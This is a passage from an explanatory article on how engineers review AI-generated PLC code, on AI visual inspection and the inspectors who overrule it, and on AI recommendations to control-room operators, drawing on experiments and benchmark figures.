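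The program also carries values over from one scan to the next, so the order of its lines matters. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shift register, a row of memory bits whose values all move along one place at a signal. The correct program updates the last bit first. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one that started with the first bit, so the new value ran through all four bits in a single scan. On a packaging line that used such a register to track rejected cartons, three cartons would have lost their reject marks. Two scans later a reset made the outputs correct again, so a test that checked only the final outputs would have passed the program.

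A controller program can give commands in the right order and still fail. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, though still within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the workpiece because the program never checks that the gripper is holding anything.

### From the prompt to the controller

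Rockwell Automation makes both PLCs and the software for programming them. Its FactoryTalk Design Studio, which runs in a web browser, includes a Copilot that writes code from an engineer's typed request. The code can be in Structured Text, a text-based programming language, or in ladder logic, which resembles a wiring diagram. According to Bacidore, in *Let generative AI be your design Copilot*, the engineer can generate code inside the ladder editor and then review the highlighted changes for approval. For larger jobs, Rockwell offers agents that read specifications and lists of inputs and outputs, identify gaps, and write a plan and then the code. In *PLC Programming Software Helps Commission Projects Faster*, Rockwell promises that engineers review and refine the recommendations before anything changes in the project.

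She can then try the code in simulation. Rockwell's Logix Echo runs it on an emulated controller, which, according to Control Global's *Rockwell brings intelligence to the smart asset lifecycle*, includes Rockwell's input and output modules and its motor drives. Another program, Emulate3D, adds a digital twin of the machine. Hannover Messe's *A new AI-orchestrated approach to industrial design processes* describes a workflow in which the code runs the twin before anyone installs hardware. Finally the engineer assigns the program to a controller and downloads it. But Rockwell Automation presents emulation and direct download as alternatives, so a manufacturer that wants every change simulated first will probably have to make that its own rule. (It should also decide who may download, since under European law some changes can turn the factory into the machine's legal builder.)

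iProUP (2026) reports that speakers at Rockwell's trade fair in November 2026 agreed that engineers must consider real plant conditions before they authorise a change. Some features of Rockwell's Copilot make this harder. According to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, nobody else in the organisation can see an engineer's conversation with the Copilot, so a colleague reviewing the code can't compare it with the request unless the engineer passes the request on. The Copilot uses at most the ten latest prompts and answers as context, so by the twelfth prompt the context may no longer include a condition mentioned in the first. After editing the project by hand, the engineer has to send an update command, or the Copilot may work from the old version.

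The Copilot can explain safety-related code but cannot modify it. This barrier is sensible but leaves a gap, because much protective logic sits in the ordinary program. For example, a rule that stops a pump before it runs dry may be in the ordinary program because the plant's designer was thinking of the pump and not of the people near it.

### What an agent can reach

In October 2026 Rockwell announced FactoryTalk Conductor, which it plans to sell from the first quarter of 2027. According to Rockwell Automation's *New software connects AI agents, skills and workflows across the automation lifecycle* (2026), an engineer will describe a task in ordinary language, and several agents will carry it out across the programming, emulation, digital-twin and operator-screen software. Customers will be able to add their own agents. The Copilot shows the engineer a proposed change soon after she asks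 for it, but with Conductor, as with Siemens' agents, she might see only the end result. Rockwell does not specify in the announcement at which points the agents must wait for her.

Rockwell has been more specific about what an AI agent can access. On 3 December, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration with the chip maker Nvidia in which an agent writes PLC code entirely offline on a computer inside the factory. The agent runs within OpenShell, software that controls which files, networks, credentials and systems it can reach. OpenShell denies access by default and grants only what an approved task requires. It can also block other attempts and record them for someone to review later.

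OpenShell enforces these limits from outside the agent, so they are much harder to get around than a prompt instruction to leave certain folders alone. They do not make the code correct, since an agent permitted to write only one pump routine can still write it badly. The manufacturer also has to decide whether an "approved task" may ever include a download to a running controller.

### A pump that can run dry

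Suppose a pump moves cleaning fluid from a supply tank to a mixing tank. An engineer asks for a routine that starts the pump when the operator presses one button and stops it when the operator presses another or the mixing tank is full. The AI tool proposes this line of Structured Text:

`PumpRun := (StartButton OR PumpRun) AND NOT StopButton AND NOT MixingTankFull;`

On every scan, the controller evaluates the right-hand side of the line and switches the pump on or off. `PumpRun` appears on both sides, so the pump keeps running after the operator releases the start button. The line matches the engineer's request exactly, but it lacks `AND NOT SupplyTankLow`, the interlock that would stop the pump when the supply tank is nearly empty. Without it, the pump can run dry and wreck its seals, and if the fluid is corrosive, a leaking seal endangers anyone standing nearby.

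The compiler, which translates the program into instructions the controller can execute, accepts the line. It would reject a misspelt name or a number where a yes-or-no value belongs, but the language has no rule that a pump must have fluid.

A reviewer sees one highlighted line, but highlighting can't mark a missing condition. She will notice the omission if she knows the pump or works from a good checklist. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checklist that covers interlocks, commands that must never be on together, and control based on a faulty sensor. In that system the AI agent goes through the checklist itself, but an engineer could use it just as well.

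People are probably better at objecting to something on the page than at noticing what is missing. When Rockwell's engineers tried an early Copilot, according to Control Global's *FactoryTalk Design Studio accelerates with generative AI* (2023), its first pump routine used latching, in which an output stays on until a separate instruction turns it off. The engineers didn't want latching, so they asked for another version. If the routine had lacked an interlock, they would have had to think of it themselves.

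Simulation reveals the fault only if the simulated supply tank runs low during the test. The faulty program will pass a test that begins with a full supply tank and ends when the mixing tank fills. It will also pass a test that feeds it a fixed list of input values in which the low-level signal never comes on.

In a formal check, a program called a model checker searches the states the code can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. Given the rule that the pump must be off whenever the supply tank is low, it should find this fault. But someone has to supply that rule, and an AI tool that derives the rules from the engineer's request may well omit it, because the request never mentioned a low supply tank. Even with the right rule, the checker may not reach a conclusion. For example, the engineer might add a five-second delay so that a ripple in the tank doesn't stop the pump. Tu and colleagues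 ran their formal checker on 32 programs with this kind of timer, and it reached no conclusion on any of the 174 rules.

| Fault in the pump routine | Compiler | Code review | Simulation | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt sensor name | Catches it | May catch it | Cannot start | Cannot start |
| No low-level interlock | Misses it | Catches it if the reviewer looks for what is absent | Catches it if the test empties the supply tank | Catches it if someone wrote the rule |
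| Low-level sensor read the wrong way round | Misses it | Catches it if the reviewer knows the wiring | Catches it if the simulated sensor behaves like the real one | Misses it if the rule contains the same mistake |

Kim and colleagues found a case in which AI-written rules repeated a mistake in an AI-written program. The program had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor signaled when the receiver had taken it. Both the code and the rules required this signal before release, so the program passed its formal check but then waited for a signal that could arrive only after it had released the workpiece.

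### Pass rates in 2026

Three research groups published tests of AI-written PLC code between August and October 2026. Their pass rates aren't comparable because each group defined success differently.

| Test | Tasks | Models | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 301 programs, with a median length of 29 lines | 8 | Programs whose outputs match a reference program after every scan | 74.6% (84.9% compile) |
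| Kim and colleagues | 100 jobs on simulated machines, in 473 variations | 6 | Cases in which the machine finishes the job correctly and on time | GPT-5.5: 84% on easy and medium jobs, 25% on hard ones |
| Tu and colleagues, separate blocks | 117 | 7 | Blocks that satisfy at least 80% of the formal rules | 72.6% with their checking system, 55.3% without its tools and skills |
| Tu and colleagues, code within existing projects | 65 | 7 | Agreement with a reference program's outputs, from 0 to 100 | 52.2 with their checking system (89.4% compile) |

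In Chen and colleagues' test, about one in eight of the programs that compiled still failed. The models passed 87% of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49% of those with more than 80. Among 157 programs that ran but produced wrong outputs, comparing outputs only on every fifth scan would have missed 34, and comparing only the last scan would have missed 98. An engineer who approves code after watching a simulated machine finish its cycle is doing something close to checking only the last scan.

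In the tests by Kim and colleagues, hard jobs involve independent tasks that share equipment, such as two requests that need the same shuttle. Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule in 65% of runs on the hard motion-control jobs, compared with under 2% on the easy ones. A run could break a safety rule and still complete the job, so a reviewer who checks only that the parts arrive will miss some violations.

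The formal test by Tu and colleagues can pass a block with a faulty interlock because the block only has to satisfy 80% of its rules. A block with five rules could break the one about the low supply tank and still count as a success. In their project test, wrong values were more common when a measurement went beyond its limit (17.3% of all results) than in normal operation (7.1%), although there may just have been more out-of-limit scenarios. Interlocks exist for these out-of-limit conditions, which are also the ones an engineer is least likely to see in a quick demonstration.

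Several methods run automatic checks on the model's code and let the model repair it. They have done better in their developers' tests than in other people's. AutoPLC, a method from 2025, feeds the compiler's error messages back to the model. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 completed 61.1% of cases on its own, 63.0% with AutoPLC and 55.4% with SemaPLC, Tu and colleagues' system. Both differences from GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance, and Kim and colleagues had to adapt the systems to their test. Still, the programs that had passed all of SemaPLC's internal checks completed only 242 of 414 cases and broke a safety rule in 81. Passing such checks is some evidence that the code works, but it doesn't replace an engineer's review.

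All these figures describe code before an engineer has worked on it. In Kim and colleagues' direct tests, each model got a single attempt without tools or feedback, whereas a Copilot user works with the model over several exchanges. The simulated machines have not been compared with physical ones. The models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 2% of Kim and colleagues' cases, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, completed 63%. Better models will leave fewer faults to find, but that may make automation bias worse.

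### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Tu and colleagues report that AI assistance cut PLC development time by an average of 45% across several internal projects. They work mainly at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, where programming and debugging a custom automation project typically takes about one person-month. One team that had expected to work overtime before a holiday finished all of a customer's PLC code in a day. Engineers still had to test the code on site, and writing it faster does not by itself shorten the testing.

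The best evidence of what happens to review under such conditions comes from ordinary business software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells a customer-support platform. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44 code changes a month, up from 21, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones had not risen.

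The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer completed about as many reviews with comments each month as before, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The share of changes that received an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

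He and colleagues do not conclude that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, because counting reversals misses defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The measure would work even less well in a factory. A web company can often restore the previous version within minutes of a complaint, but the missing pump interlock may go unnoticed for months, until the supply tank first runs low, and restoring the old program won't repair the seal.

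Open-source AI projects show a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares review rates in more than 2,000 code repositories. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few people who submit many changes account for most of it. A plant with two controls engineers could easily develop the same gap if one of them is enthusiastic about agents.

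Using AI to review the code may help, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds no support for the idea that it removes the difficulty. The paper describes developers who turned to AI review because they could not keep up. In the same study, 89% reported checking whether the AI's comments were valid, which is itself review work. A supplier's contract may require the factory to review output, but the factory still has to find the time to do it.

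### Two hundred code blocks

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a plant accepts 200 AI-written code blocks in a year and 10 are faulty. If review catches 70% of the faulty blocks, 3 get through. If simulation then catches 60% of those, about one faulty block a year reaches a machine on average.

The calculation assumes that the faults that review misses are no harder for simulation to catch than the others. Suppose instead that seven of the ten faults are wrong values or wrong sequences, which review catches, and three are missing interlocks that nobody thought of. Simulation would still catch six of the ten, but the reviewer has already found all six, so the three missing interlocks reach the machines. In the best case, simulation's six would include those three, and no faults would get through. A manufacturer that knows only the two catch rates therefore can't tell whether to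 expect no faults or three to reach its machines.

If a plant produces more code but its reviewers have no more time, more faults reach the machines. Suppose the plant doubles its output to 400 blocks, with 20 faults, and hurried review now catches only half of them. Simulation catches six of the remaining ten, and four reach the machines, more than three times as many as before.

Two checks are most likely to miss the same faults when one person or one model does both. If the engineer didn't consider that the supply tank could run low when she wrote the request, she will probably overlook it again when she reads the code and sets up the simulation. An AI tool that writes its own tests has the same problem. Chen and colleagues had the model write its tests first, then write the code in a separate session without access to them. This separation, several attempts per task, and repairs guided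 by the compiler together raised the pass rate from 74.6% to 83.3%. But they note that the same misunderstanding of the requirement can still appear in both the code and the tests.

The manufacturer can reduce the overlap by bringing in someone with different knowledge. The technician who last replaced the pump's seals could write the test cases before anyone has seen the code. Design Studio also lets a company keep a library of approved code, so the plant could require every pump routine to use a standard block that includes the low-level stop. Before the pump handles any product, someone can trip the supply tank's level switch by hand and see whether the pump stops.

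## AI visual inspection and the inspector's override

Although it may take months to find out that a pump doesn't stop when its supply tank runs low, somebody can examine a circuit board the same day an AI camera system passes or rejects it and learn whether the AI was right. Researchers have therefore been able to count how often inspectors are right or wrong to overrule an AI.

### From image to verdict

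A camera photographs each part, and a neural network trained on earlier photographs turns the picture into a score. A high score means a probable defect in some tools and a probable good part in others. Somebody has to set the threshold that turns the score into a pass or fail.

Zebra's *Understanding Thresholds*, a help page for machine-vision software, describes 36 images in which good parts scored between 7 and 31 and bad ones between 56 and 107, so any threshold between 31 and 56 sorts them perfectly. When the scores of good and bad parts overlap, however, every threshold passes some defects or rejects some good parts. The software therefore allows two thresholds. Parts that score between them still get a verdict, but the software marks it as not confident, and Zebra advises inspecting those parts again.

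The factory chooses the threshold. *Standard Type Red Analyze Parameters*, from Cognex, another maker of inspection software, explains that the user can set a separate threshold for each type of defect and change it without retraining the network. A plant can therefore be strict about cracks and lenient about discolouration. But a supervisor facing a growing pile of rejects could also loosen a threshold in a minute, and parts that would have failed earlier that day would pass. The manufacturer has to decide who may change the thresholds.

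### Ten thousand parts

Suppose a camera system inspects 10,000 parts and 1% are defective. The system flags 95% of the defective parts and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It catches 95 defects, misses 5 and raises 198 false alarms, so about two out of three flagged parts are good.

The system judges 98% of the parts correctly, but a machine that passed every part would be correct on 99%. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) reports the same problem with circuit-board data, where a dummy program that always gave the most common answer was 99.2% accurate and beat all but one of the trained models.

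The plant could cut false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a part. The second row of the table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Setting | Defects missed | False alarms | Parts to re-check | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5 | 198 | 293 | 0.48 |
| Lenient | 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.80 |

The sensitive setting requires 193 extra checks and flags 15 more defects, or about 13 checks per defect. It is worth using if a defect that leaves the factory costs more than 13 checks. This can't be determined from the images, but it is surely true of a brake part and probably false of a bottle cap.

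Cognex also offers an automatic threshold, which maximises the F1 score, a statistic that treats missed defects and false alarms as equally bad. Here it would select the lenient setting and let four times as many defects through, whether the factory made brakes or bottle caps. A manufacturer that uses the automatic threshold has still made the decision, but without considering how serious each kind of mistake is for its own products.

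Besides adjusting the threshold, a plant can change how it interprets the model's detections. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) turned a factory's existing acceptance criteria into ten rules for doing this. With the same model and thresholds, the system still wrongly rejected 10.9% of good parts, down from 57.6%, and caught all 104 defective components in the test. The test was small, with 276 good components. Most of the false alarms had come from treating every mark as a defect, although the plant already had rules for which marks mattered. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) expect people's work in quality control to shift further towards refining such criteria.

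### What the inspector never sees

In many plants an inspector re-checks only the flagged parts. In the example, she gets 293 of them and can clear the 198 false alarms. She does not re-check the five defective parts that the AI missed, which are already on their way to the customer. Her review therefore cannot increase the number of defects caught, and it lowers that number if she clears a part that really is defective.

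Figures from security screening give an idea of how large that loss might be. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares inspectors and a detection model on 33,819 images, with an expert deciding who was right. The model missed 339 prohibited items and raised 4,952 false alarms, while the inspectors missed 840 and raised 1,224. If the inspectors had made the same decisions but seen only the images the model flagged, false alarms would have fallen to 479, but missed items would have risen to 1,179, because an item would have been missed if either the model or the inspectors failed to detect it.

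At those rates, the inspector would clear about 179 of the 198 false alarms among the 10,000 parts, but also about 10 of the 95 real defects that were flagged. About 15 defects would then leave the factory instead of 5. This is worthwhile if one escaped defect costs less than about 18 good parts. Factory inspectors may do better or worse than security staff, but any plant that re-checks flagged parts risks letting more defects through in order to save good parts.

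The usual remedy is to inspect a random sample of the passed parts, but this has limited effect. If the plant inspects 200 of the 9,707 passed parts perfectly, it has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the five missed defects. For a 95% chance, it would have to inspect about 4,400 parts, nearly half of those passed, and inspecting all of them might then make more sense.

Sampling is much better at showing that the system has deteriorated. Suppose a dirty lens makes it miss 50 of the 100 defects in each batch. A sample of 200 from each batch would then turn up about one defect on average, compared with one every ten batches when the system works normally. The plant should decide beforehand how many missed defects in the samples will stop the line, because a single one could be chance. It can also send parts with known defects past the camera at the start of each shift. This is cheaper,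 but it tests only for the kinds of defect the plant has kept examples of.

Pfab and Rothering show that a carefully chosen threshold can quickly fail. In their case, an older optical machine flags circuit boards, most of them wrongly, and an AI model dismisses false alarms before an operator sees them. They wanted the model to remove at least 40% of the checks while dismissing no more than 1% of the real defects. Two models met both targets on average in testing, but on data from later production they dismissed between 5% and 15% of the real defects in each of five successive periods. The data had changed over time, and a test set drawn at random from the earlier period did not reveal this.

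To notice such a failure, someone has to establish which boards were truly defective, which is the work the tool is meant to spare people. Pfab and Rothering suggest random sampling as a simple starting point. A vendor's quoted labour saving should therefore subtract the cost of the people who keep checking the boards that passed.

### The experiment at Siemens

The fullest evidence on overrides in a factory comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment run in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Of the 56 employees who took part, the analysis excluded 6 who ran out of time and 2 who approved every board. The remaining 48 had worked for 13.8 years on average and knew the products.

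Each worker judged images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board, and used a copy of the factory's normal inspection screen. The AI scored each board from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but did not say how often.

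Workers were randomly assigned to see either the AI's score alone or the score with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the board looked unlike a good one. The heatmap came from the same AI and did not make the AI more accurate.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The counts in the table are rounded averages per worker, calculated from the published percentages.

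| Per 200 boards | AI alone | Worker with score | Worker with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled (of 5) | – | 4 | 5 |
| Correct AI verdicts overruled (of 195) | – | 13 | 3 |
| Defective boards missed (of 28) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected (of 172) | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Experienced workers who saw only the AI's score made about 13 errors on 200 items, while the AI alone made 5. They overruled 86.4% of the AI's mistakes, but also 6.5% of its correct verdicts. Because 195 of the AI's verdicts were correct, the workers introduced more errors than they corrected.

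This is the opposite of automation bias, and it isn't unique to Siemens. According to research summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but less than its reliability warrants. A score of 84 on its own also gives the worker little to check, because it marks the board as suspect without showing where to look. If she searches the whole board for a few seconds and finds nothing, she may reasonably conclude that the AI was wrong.

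A heatmap lets the inspector go straight to the suspicious spot. The heatmap group spent no longer on each board, and 73.1% of them did better than the AI alone. Their advantage came almost entirely from judging good boards more accurately, since they found 93.0% of the defects and the AI found 92.9%. The averages imply that they caught nearly all the defects the AI had missed but approved about two that it had flagged. If the same workers had seen only flagged boards, they could not have caught the AI's misses, and about four defects would have got through instead of two.

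Senoner and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the score made people perform worse than they would have alone. One board in seven was defective, a far higher rate than these workers normally see. The session was also too short to show whether workers grow careless after weeks of correct verdicts.

### When the heatmap is wrong

Heatmaps helped at Siemens partly because they usually marked the right place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested what happens when the mark is in the wrong place. In a simulated chocolate factory, 30 volunteers looked for a small fracture in a mould of 81 bars. The "AI" was a script, so the researchers could control exactly where its red box appeared.

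When the box surrounded the fracture, errors fell from 32.7% to 1.9%, but when the AI correctly detected a fault and the box marked an intact bar, errors rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking showed that with a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the actual fracture in 54% of cases instead of 75%. They made more errors because they checked the box, found nothing there and approved the chocolate. When the AI wrongly classified a mould as sound, people overlooked the fault 43% of the time in the blocks without boxes and 51% in the blocks with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

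Boxes still halved the overall error rate, even though the system was wrong in 30% of cases, so a manufacturer would usually want them. But the harm from misplaced boxes falls on particular faults. If the system always misplaces the box for the same kind of defect, inspectors may keep missing that defect even as the overall error rate falls.

Later work suggests that explanations may help less than the Siemens result implies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on various classification tasks and found that explanations added only a small gain over AI advice alone. Studies with a greater risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The Siemens task was unusually well suited to explanations because a worker could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing.

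A heatmap can also look convincing without showing what drove the model's verdict. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps on images of semiconductor wafers by erasing the areas marked as important. If those areas mattered, the model's confidence should drop sharply. By this measure, some pairings of model and heatmap method were more than twice as faithful as others, and the more accurate models had the less faithful heatmaps. The ranking reversed when the researchers blurred the areas instead of erasing them, so a buyer should ask a vendor how it tested its heatmaps as well as how they scored.

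Müller's conference paper *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* examines faults that are a matter of judgment, such as a blemish on an edible chocolate bar. Heatmaps made people discard more bars with large, faint faults and fewer with small, obvious ones, but only when they relied on the heatmap without inspecting the original image. A plant can prevent this by showing the original image first.

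Whether inspectors judge a part before or after seeing the AI's score may matter most for the doubtful parts between Zebra's two thresholds, which are the natural ones to send to a person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 general questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made them more accurate on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it had answered incorrectly. This imbalance disappeared when participants instead worked on parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers. An inspector could likewise record whether a solder joint is intact before seeing the score.

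Inspectors may also stop looking at the product when an AI inspects it. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robotic cell that inspects cooker hoods, where operators looked at the hood 82% less often than before. The paper reasonably treats this as a lighter visual workload, but the defect detector was only about 85% accurate, so somebody still needed to look. Several operators felt less engaged and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

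### When overriding improves the result

Whether overrides help depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of verdicts the AI gets wrong, *r* the share of those wrong verdicts that the inspector overrules, and *w* the share of correct verdicts that she overrules. Overriding reduces the total number of errors if

*e* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

At Siemens, the AI was wrong 2.5% of the time (*e*). Workers given only a score corrected 86.4% of its errors (*r*) but also overrode 6.5% of its correct judgments (*w*), so their overrides would have reduced errors only if the AI had been wrong more than 7% of the time. Heatmaps lowered that threshold to about 1.4%, below the AI's actual error rate, so overriding then reduced errors.

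If the AI's error rate fell to 1% and the workers kept their habits, even the heatmap group would make the results worse. This could become a problem for contracts that require human review of every output, because inspection models keep improving while inspectors may keep making wrong overrides at the same rate. The inspector may still be worth keeping, since she might override less often as the AI improved, and a new kind of defect can suddenly raise the error rate *e*.

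The formula also counts all errors equally, which factories seldom do. Senoner and colleagues repeated their experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays with an AI that found only 71.4% of the lesions. Radiologists who saw heatmaps found 90.4%, but each raised about ten false alarms, compared with three for the AI alone. They made twice as many errors as the AI, but a patient would still prefer them because they missed fewer lesions. The heatmaps did not make them more sceptical of the AI. They overruled 50.8% of its wrong verdicts, while radiologists who saw only its score overruled 57.7%.

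A manufacturer can estimate *r* and *w* for its own line by mixing parts whose condition is known into the normal flow and comparing the AI's verdicts with the inspector's. It should do this before using her corrections to retrain the system, as an article in Quality Digest recommends. Among the Siemens workers with only a score, about three in four overrides were wrong, so a plant that retrained its model on them without checking would have trained it mostly on mistakes.

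A plant can set different rules for rejecting a part the AI has passed and for clearing one it has flagged. If the part could hurt someone, the plant might let any inspector reject it, but require a second person to examine a flagged part, without seeing the first inspector's decision, before anyone clears it. A quick look by one inspector is enough to clear a flagged bottle cap.

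## AI recommendations that a control-room operator must approve

Control-room operators have less time to question an AI's recommendation than inspectors, who can set a part aside and come back to it later. An operator may have to decide while the pressure in a tank is falling and a dozen alarms are sounding.

### The operator's work

In a process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, automatic controllers make routine adjustments to keep temperatures, flows and pressures near their targets, while an operator supervises them from a set of screens. When a value leaves its permitted range, an alarm sounds, and the operator has to work out what has gone wrong and how to correct it. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, point out that the operator must combine many readings with information the screens may not show, such as the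 weather, and predict the effect of each possible action.

Their simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has the usual control-room equipment. Diagrams of the tanks, pipes and valves show live readings, graphs show how the readings have changed, and a list shows which of the plant's 80 alarms are active. Some are nuisance alarms that need no action. To make a manual adjustment, the operator switches a controller out of automatic mode and enters a value. If the equipment itself is faulty, the operator calls a supervisor, who sends someone out to it.

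Operators also follow written procedures. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the procedure for each alarm starts with troubleshooting, then moves to the corrective action and ends with a check that the action worked. An AI recommendation can replace much of the troubleshooting, which is the slow part.

Troubleshooting is hardest when one fault sets off many alarms, because the list shows them in the order they arrived and the first may not be near the cause. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in ten minutes, according to *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management* (Ung, 2025). A tool that identified the likely cause would have helped them a great deal.

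### Agents that recommend or initiate

On 21 October 2026, Schneider Electric, which makes industrial control equipment, announced that it was working with Nvidia and the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise to develop AI agents for industrial plants. According to Chemical Processing, the agents will identify emerging problems, assess how they could affect operations, and "recommend or initiate corrective actions", while staff keep control of critical decisions. The first uses will be cybersecurity, saving energy and monitoring control systems.

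"Recommend or initiate" covers both advisory mode and closed loop. Suppose an agent finds that a cooling-water pump is running faster than it needs to. Whether it should lower the speed itself or ask the operator first depends on what the pump cools. If the water goes to an office building, the change hardly matters, but if it goes to a reactor, the spare flow may be needed to protect the plant on a hot afternoon. The manufacturer has to decide in advance which decisions are critical, and someone thinking mainly about energy bills could easily misclassify this one.

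The agents build on Schneider software that CMPC Chile, a pulp and paper producer, has used for three years to monitor the health of its control systems. That experience should help an agent detect a failing controller, but it is weaker evidence that an agent would recommend the right change to the process that the controller runs.

### Advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested AI recommendations on 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. One group of 23 used on-screen procedures, and the other 25 also received suggestions from an AI system. Both groups dealt with three process upsets.

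In the first, the automatic control of nitrogen flow into the methanol tank fails and the pressure drops. The AI model detects that the flow is too low for a controller in automatic mode, infers a control failure, and recommends switching to manual with a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second AI component narrows this to 5.6. The system ignores the second value if it falls outside the recommended range, so the precise number the operator receives has already passed one check.

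In the second upset, the nitrogen supply itself fails. The model first diagnoses a control valve fault, then corrects the diagnosis ten seconds later after re-evaluating the data. It then recommends starting a backup supply, which takes two minutes, and reducing pump power in the meantime. An operator who approved the first diagnosis within those ten seconds would be acting on an error.

The third upset is a cooling fault that nobody can repair from the control room. The operator has to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator fixes the fault.

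The table gives average times in seconds for 21 people in each group. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Upset | First step, without AI | First step, with AI | Main adjustment, without AI | Main adjustment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259* |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Cooling control fails | 190 | 117* | 788 | 680* |

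The AI helped most when the operator needed to find and respond to one fault. It made no clear difference in the cooling upset, where much of the work was watching a temperature and waiting for somebody else.

The group with AI felt less frustrated, but its overall workload score was about the same as the other group's. It also did worse on questions the researchers asked during the upsets about what was happening in the plant. Yet when participants rated their own awareness afterwards, the two groups did not clearly differ. The people with AI seem to have followed the plant less closely without realising it, so a shift manager can't detect this just by asking the operators.

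*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider version of the experiment, with 92 participants in four groups. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps in it. Many preferred the written procedures, and participants stopped using the AI when its suggestions seemed to conflict with those procedures. Others used the AI only when they had no time to work through a procedure, which was also when they had the least time to check its suggestions.

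Ung tested a diagnostic tool on 20 chemical engineering students, who each handled two faults in a simulated chemical plant, one with the tool and one without. One fault set off 15 alarms and the other 27. After every third alarm, up to the twelfth, the tool updated a short list of likely causes, each with a percentage. Students answered more questions about the state of the plant correctly when they had the tool, the opposite of the formaldehyde result. This may be because Ung's tool only listed likely causes and left students to work out the remedy, while the formaldehyde system also supplied the remedy. But the two experiments measured awareness in different ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The thesis abstract reports a lower workload with the tool, although the detailed results show no significant effect on workload.

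Such help is much older than today's AI. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, found that a diagnostic system for a simulated nuclear plant helped people with faults that had several causes and with faults they had not practised. That is a good reason to have one in a control room, where the worst upset may be one nobody on shift has seen before.

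### When the advice is wrong

In a second experiment, Ung gave 20 participants one correct and one incorrect diagnosis. A researcher secretly controlled the "AI", and participants knew it could make mistakes. When the diagnosis was correct, they took corrective action after an average of 64 seconds for one fault and 68 for the other. When it was wrong, they took 141 and 174 seconds, and the odds that they chose the right action were about one-seventh as high. The alarms and readings were the same in both cases and were sufficient to find the true cause.

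Everyone in that experiment received a diagnosis, so it can't show whether a wrong diagnosis is worse than none. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to run the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and divided them into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed and corrected faults without help. The second had an automated aid that named the fault, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out the actions once the student approved.

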